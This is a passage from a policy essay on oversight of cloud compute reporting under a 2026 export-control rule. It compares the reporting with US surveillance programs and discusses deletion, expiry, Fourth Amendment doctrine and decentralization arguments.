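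BIS could reasonably object that the reports might catch few people because the rule deters them. If every Chinese company stopped trying to rent restricted capacity, the reports would catch nobody and the rule would be a complete success. This is the reason to run the undercover tests. Deterrence becomes a plausible explanation if data centers keep catching the GAO's fake customers and almost no real ones turn up. If the fake customers get through easily, a low count means the checks are failing.

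Congress could also make the routine reports expire if they reveal no previously unknown restricted customer for two years and the undercover tests don't show that the checks work, unless it votes to continue them. Demands for a particular customer's file could go on, since their value doesn't depend on collecting information about everybody else.

### Delete what nobody needs

If the checks flagged a different 500 innocent customers each year, BIS would have files on 5,000 innocent customers and about 90 real diverters after a decade. An analyst who later searched for a company's name might find that someone had once reported it and treat that as grounds for suspicion. BIS should therefore delete the documents behind a report within 90 days of clearing the customer, and delete any report that nobody has opened within a year. It should delete other reports after five years unless they belong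 to an open case.

Analysts may object that a front company can look harmless in 2027 and suspicious in 2029, when a second report reveals the pattern. They would lose some information, but BIS could ask the supplier and the data center for their own copies. BIS should keep only its decision to clear the customer, with the date and the reason. That record would spare the customer the same inquiry each time a provider repeats the mistake.

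Deletion can also destroy evidence that the agency's critics need. In early 2014, the NSA was due to delete phone records that had reached their five-year limit, while people were suing over the program. Judge Walton at first refused to let the government keep the records for the lawsuits. A judge in California then ordered the government to preserve them, and Walton allowed it to do so under restrictions. A compute law should settle this in advance by moving expiring records that are needed for lawsuits to the GAO, where BIS analysts can't search them.

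### Write an expiry that stops the collection

The November rule has no expiry date, and neither does the 2018 export law behind it. An earlier law, the Export Administration Act, expired in August 2001, but that did not force Congress to make a decision. Presidents kept the export regulations in force for the next 17 years by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. They had a good reason, since otherwise anyone could have exported sensitive technology.

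A compute law should therefore keep the chip licensing rules from expiring. If they lapsed, a restricted company could wait for the expiry date, and a president would be under great pressure to use emergency powers again. The duty to file routine reports and the power to make bulk demands should end after four years, and every instruction, letter or approval that depends on them should end the same day. A judge could give BIS up to 90 days to finish a demand already in progress. Congress should also bar officials from using emergency powers or ordinary record-keeping rules to collect the same information afterwards.

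An accidental lapse would do less harm here than in surveillance. An agency can't recover a phone call that nobody intercepted, but cloud companies usually keep their customer records for years. If Congress let the power expire during a dispute over an appointment and restored it four months later, BIS could recover most of the records it had missed.

Congress could set the power to expire at the end of May in an odd-numbered year, months away from the usual budget deadlines and from any session between an election and a new Congress. The GAO would publish its evaluation the previous September, including the results of the undercover tests and the number of customers BIS had found only through the reports. Each chamber could adopt a rule guaranteeing a separate vote on renewal, with time for amendments.

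## Judge how far the comparison with surveillance holds

Giving the government an opponent in court, an outside auditor and a fixed date for renewal costs money and slows officials down. The cost is justified only if compute reporting would otherwise go wrong as surveillance did. The case for expecting that is an argument by analogy:

1. American oversight of secret surveillance failed.
2. It failed because the programs were secret, judges heard only the government, agencies reported on themselves, and presidents could dismiss overseers or leave their seats empty.
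3. Compute reporting has the same features.
4. Oversight of compute reporting will therefore fail in the same way unless Congress changes them.

The analogy between customer reporting and surveillance is strong only if the features they share are the ones that caused the trouble with surveillance, and if no difference between the two programs offsets those features.

### Did surveillance oversight fail?

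Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, gave the broadest defense of this oversight in his book *Power and Constraint* (2012). He argued that after September 11 an unusually large number of people were watching the president, including judges, legislators, inspectors general, journalists, human-rights lawyers and the government's own attorneys. Together they forced the Bush administration to change its detention, interrogation and surveillance policies. President Obama kept much of what remained, partly because it had survived that scrutiny.

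Goldsmith had been one of those attorneys. In 2004, as head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, he concluded that part of Bush's warrantless surveillance program had no adequate legal basis. Bush renewed the program anyway, but when the department's leaders and the FBI director prepared to resign, he stopped one part of it, the bulk collection of records about Americans' internet messages. The collection resumed that July with the FISA court's approval, and the NSA then broke the court's rules for five years without the judges knowing.

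The lawyers' resistance worked, but the official overseer who took over from them relied on the agency's account. Goldsmith's book also came out a year before the Snowden disclosures, when the phone-records program was still secret. The people who did the most in these episodes were officials willing to resign and journalists willing to publish secrets, and Congress can't require that willingness by law.

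Defenders can also point out that in 2014 the PCLOB saw no sign that anyone had deliberately used Section 702 for illegitimate purposes. The NSA's inspector general listed 12 cases of deliberate misuse of the agency's surveillance systems over about ten years, several of them by employees spying on their partners. Nobody has shown that the NSA used its post-2001 programs for the kind of political spying the Church investigation exposed.

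The FISA court's near-perfect approval rate is its critics' best-known evidence, but it proves little because the government may be sending the judges only strong applications. In *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, Clarke explains that the government has a reason to do this, because losing is embarrassing, and is able to, because lawyers who have filed thousands of applications know what the court accepts. Judges also approve almost every request for a "sneak and peek" warrant, which lets police search first and tell the owner later, and Clarke asks the FISA court's critics whether they object to those hearings too. He accepts that secrecy and one-sided hearings are reasonable worries. His explanation doesn't help the court's defenders either, because if the judges became careless, the government would learn that and send weaker applications, and the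 approval rate would stay the same.

A better criticism concerns the kind of work the court took on. *No Longer a Neutral Magistrate* (Mondale, Stein and Fisher, 2016) argued that the court had lost its neutral role in the wake of the war on terror. Walter Mondale had served on the Church committee and was vice president when Congress created the court. A magistrate ordinarily decides whether there is enough evidence to search one place or watch one person. From 2004 the FISA court also approved whole programs, and most of the known failures happened in those programs. The alert list, the bundled messages and the FBI's improper searches all arose under general rules that a judge had approved in advance. The surveillance of Carter Page is the main exception.

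A fairer summary is therefore that surveillance oversight failed badly on bulk programs and less badly on individual requests. That record is a stronger warning about demands for every cloud customer's file than about a license application that names one customer.

### Did secrecy and one-sided hearings cause the failures?

Secrecy probably explains why the phone-records program survived so long. It lasted seven years in secret and only two more after the Guardian exposed it. But secrecy does not explain the survival of Section 702, which Congress renewed in 2018 and again in 2024, when its members and the public knew a great deal about it. Many legislators thought Section 702 was worth its risks.

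A second test is Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies with lawyers on both sides. In February 2015 it ruled that British access to data from the NSA's programs had been unlawful until December 2014, because the public could not see the rules governing it. Privacy groups had brought the case after the Snowden disclosures, so the tribunal's ability to hear both sides did not help until someone knew enough to complain.

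The evidence on one-sided hearings is weaker. FISA court judges accepted the government's reading of "relevant" for years, and the Second Circuit rejected it after hearing the ACLU. But a trial judge who also heard the ACLU had sided with the government, and Yahoo lost after a contested hearing. An opposing lawyer makes a judge more likely to notice a weak argument, but the record doesn't show by how much.

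Self-reporting has the clearest link to the failures. Shackford, in *Rubber stumped spying*, considered the inaccurate information given to judges a worse problem than their supposed willingness to approve everything. But the NSA misdescribed the alert list partly because nobody at the agency understood the whole system, and the four-step argument leaves out complexity as a cause. BIS should be easier to audit, because license applications and ownership papers are much simpler than a system that compares millions of phone calls with a watchlist every day.

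Empty seats on the PCLOB contributed to the oversight failures between 2004 and 2013, because the board had no members for more than four of those years. President Trump's dismissal of members in 2025 came too late to have caused those failures. The fear that a president will fire a compute watchdog rests on the recent dismissals and the court rulings about them.

The four-step argument also omits fear of the enemy. Judges and legislators did not want to be blamed for the next attack. The executive branch also gets more constitutional latitude when it deals with foreign threats, according to an interview in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Has the FISA Court Gone Too Far?* Compute reporting raises a similar fear about China. According to the essay on remote access in Issues in Science and Technology, each day of delay risks letting China develop AI that threatens American security. An official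 who refuses a doubtful demand will therefore worry about being the person who let a Chinese military contractor through.

### Chip hours and phone calls

The programs differ most in what a single record reveals. In a study published in 2016, Stanford researchers collected phone records, without call content, from 823 volunteers. From the phone numbers alone, they inferred that one volunteer had a heart-rhythm disorder and another owned a semiautomatic rifle, and they confirmed both. A compute report might reveal commercially valuable information, such as that a company in Singapore rents 1,000 chips and has a parent company in Shenzhen, but it would not reveal anything about a person's health.

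| | Bulk phone records | Compute reports under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whose records | Most Americans with a phone | Companies renting chips abroad, and their owners |
| How many | Billions | Probably thousands of reports to BIS a year, and many more files held by suppliers |
| What they show | Whom a person called, when and for how long | Who owns a customer, how much computing power it rents and for what purpose |
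| The legal basis | A secret court order | A published regulation, with unpublished letters to some suppliers |
| Who outside the agency approves a demand | A judge, after hearing the government | Nobody |
| What officials can do next | Investigate the person | Investigate, refuse a license or stop a shipment |

Price keeps private individuals out of the largest category, since a customer using 760 H100s all year at $2 per chip-hour would pay more than $13 million. The people who appear are mostly owners and directors, whose passports and addresses are in the ownership files. Those files also cover customers far below the threshold, including small firms whose owners are easy to identify.

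The number of records depends on rules that officials can change quickly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let companies export up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per customer each year without a license, according to National Law Review. The November rule replaced this limit with a threshold less than half as high, which counts the access a data center provides instead of the size of a shipment. Because export controls are exempt from ordinary rulemaking, BIS could halve the threshold again without first asking for public comments. A thousand reports a year could become fifty thousand, although even that would be tiny compared with the number of records in the phone program.

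### What the Constitution protects

Customers can't rely much on the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. In 1976 the Baltimore police, without a warrant, had a phone company record the numbers a robbery suspect dialed from home. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). According to Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026), the justices held that people cannot legitimately expect privacy for what they choose to give someone else. The Court had treated bank records the same way in 1976. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Judge Eagan relied on it in 2013 when she found that bulk collection of phone records raised no Fourth Amendment problem.

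The Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they obtain as little as seven days of a phone's location records. *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026) attributes this ruling to how revealing such records are. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on June 29, the Court held by six votes to three that police had also conducted a search when, investigating a robbery in Virginia, they had Google identify phones within 150 meters of a credit union. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's view that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". The Court did not decide whether the police's warrant was good enough.

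Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, draw two questions from the decision. A court should ask how sensitive the data are, and whether the person shared them because they wanted the company to see or use them. For compute, the answers depend on the record:

- A customer hands over a share register so that the data center will check it. That is sharing in the ordinary sense, and the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect it.
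- Model weights and training data on a rented machine belong to the customer, who has no wish for the provider to read them. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves To The Cloud* (2026) suggests that the Court's reasoning could extend to other cloud data that a user "reasonably views as his own".
- Logs of chip use fall in between. The customer creates them just by using the service, as a phone user creates location records. But the provider needs them to send a bill, as the phone company needed the numbers dialed in Baltimore, and they reveal much less than a person's movements.

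Business customers abroad are in a weaker position than this suggests. The Supreme Court held in 1950 that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals, and in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property in Mexico from an American search. A Malaysian company whose file BIS obtains from a supplier in Taiwan has almost no constitutional argument against this. The Court also stated in *Carpenter* that its ruling did not address collection involving foreign affairs or national security.

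The two programs are therefore closely alike in law. The phone program's main legal limit was the wording of a statute, which the government stretched. Most limits on compute reporting will also have to come from Congress. Congress protected bank customers through the Right to Financial Privacy Act, two years after the Court denied them constitutional protection.

### Where compute is worse

Compute reports go to an agency that can refuse more chips to a customer's data center, whereas the NSA could not disconnect anyone's phone. Under the 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department could also have ordered a provider to close a customer's account. Allison and Triolo expected even friendly governments to be wary of that power, since nobody outside Washington would know how officials made the decision.

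A customer that loses its servers can suffer within hours. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49 percent owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Microsoft soon cut off the refiner's email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Nayara had the money to sue quickly and a local court that could hear the case. A developer in Jakarta whose data center can't get an American license has no decision addressed to it that it could challenge, and no obvious court to go to.

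The power is stronger because there are few providers. Officials who persuade three cloud companies reach about two-thirds of the market, and a developer that all three refuse may find no other supplier with enough chips. Chip design is another point of control. Holland & Knight notes that under the November rule, chip designers based outside a list of favored countries can't qualify as "authorized", and that Israeli firms face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

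Trade secrets create a different problem. Officials can often release the outline of an old intelligence operation once the danger has passed, but a developer's plans for its next model are most valuable to rivals just when an outsider would need to see the file to correct a mistake. A database showing who was training large models, and where, would also interest hackers such as the China-linked group that broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023 and read the email of Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary.

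A judge at least approved the phone program, but an error in BIS's files may never reach anyone who is required to question it.

Because of these differences, compute reporting is much less likely than the phone program to expose people's private lives, but more likely to make a company lose its business. It could also give officials a way to put pressure on AI developers they dislike.

### Report now, with the usual safeguards

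Supporters of reporting think ordinary regulation can handle this. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology backs a proposal by Asad Ramzanali, whose *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* appeared in the same magazine in winter 2026. According to the essay, reporting would formalize checks that providers already make in some cases, and both the Trump and Biden administrations had proposed it. The essay adds that banks have long identified customers and reported suspicious ones without putting anyone's finances under surveillance.

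The bank comparison is the weak part of the argument, because many privacy advocates call bank reporting surveillance. When the Supreme Court upheld reports of large cash transactions in 1974, two of the six justices in the majority warned that a more intrusive version could violate legitimate expectations of privacy. A reporting duty could also work against Ramzanali's own aim by making the cloud market less competitive, because Amazon can bear compliance costs more easily than a small rival can.

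Supporters have better arguments. The rules apply to businesses with lawyers and lobbyists, and most of the rules are public. Allison and Triolo expected officials to argue that the 2024 proposal would at first apply only to a few foreign companies able to train the most advanced models. For a scheme that small, an inspector general and an ordinary right of appeal might be enough. The November rule is broader, and it denies most companies the ordinary court review that supporters assume they have.

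### Build the safeguards first

The reformers include some of the people who first proposed compute reporting. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues warned that controlling compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power. They recommended exempting small users, developing technology that verifies facts without revealing private data, attaching procedural safeguards to every control and reviewing the controls periodically.

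Surveillance reformers have worked out the details further. In *Introducing Independence to the FISC*, Chin (2021) proposed a permanent special advocate for the FISA court and audits of approved applications. Chin also answered objections about delay and candor like those Judge Bates raised.

The best argument for setting up oversight before reporting begins is that fixing it later takes a long time. Congress created the FISA court in 1978 but did not provide a regular way for it to hear opposing arguments until 2015. By then the agencies had databases, established practices and allies on the congressional committees, and each reform threatened something that worked for them. Adding an access log is much easier before a database holds any records.

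Waiting for a careful compute law could cause a long delay. Commerce never finished the 2024 proposal, and a Congress that struggles to renew a major surveillance law might take years to pass one for compute. Restricted companies could keep renting chips during that time. The November rule is already in force, but reformers can still insist on safeguards before Congress adds domestic cloud reporting or gives BIS clear power to demand customer files in bulk, the steps most like the phone program.

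### Avoid creating a control point

Advocates of decentralized AI think the reformers are too optimistic. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing and monitoring AI development would concentrate power in a few companies and the governments that supervise them. If AI is as powerful as its regulators fear, he reasoned, people who want political power will seek control of it above all else. He would regulate harmful uses and let many people build the models. Similarly, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warned in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting who may have advanced AI creates single points of failure.

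Congress gave the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board independence, expert members and access to secrets, but one president emptied most of its seats in a week. Any safeguard that depends on officials obeying the law is weakest under a government that doesn't want to obey it, which is when people would need it most.

But much of the concentration of computing power exists without any reporting law. A few companies own most of the chips because large clusters are expensive, and they already know who their customers are. Without reporting, they would still hold those records and could still cut customers off, with less outside scrutiny. Training across scattered machines is possible, but the first serious attempts were small. In late 2024, Prime Intellect coordinated a run across three continents, using up to 112 H100s at a time, to train a model with 10 billion parameters. By the usual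 formula, the run took about 6×10^22 operations, roughly a fifth of what GPT-3 had needed four years earlier. Decentralized runs have probably grown since, but so have the largest centralized ones.

Howard's opponents stress that wide distribution also carries a risk. If models can help design pathogens and thousands of groups can train them, seizing a single office wouldn't give anyone control of them all, but nobody could stop the most dangerous groups. How much weight this risk deserves depends on how dangerous the models are, which we can't learn from the surveillance record.

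In a January 2025 essay, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described a possible emergency control that would be harder to use against an individual. Large AI chips would run only with weekly approval from several international bodies. Each approval would cover either all the chips or none, so officials could not shut down a company they disliked while sparing its competitors. But the control could not help find a particular restricted customer, because it would not distinguish between customers.

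Allison and Triolo describe a less drastic way to divide the power. Developers would report to their own governments, which would exchange selected facts under agreed rules, and American cloud companies would confirm only that a customer had filed its report. A French developer's training plans would stay with the French government unless it chose to share them. That could have eased complaints like those of a group of French AI experts, who had warned that the American plan threatened trade secrets and might "reinforce American dominance". An American president could not take control of the whole system by replacing one official. But the arrangement would do little about Chinese companies, the customers the November rule is meant to stop, unless China joined or the participating governments made separate rules for outsiders.
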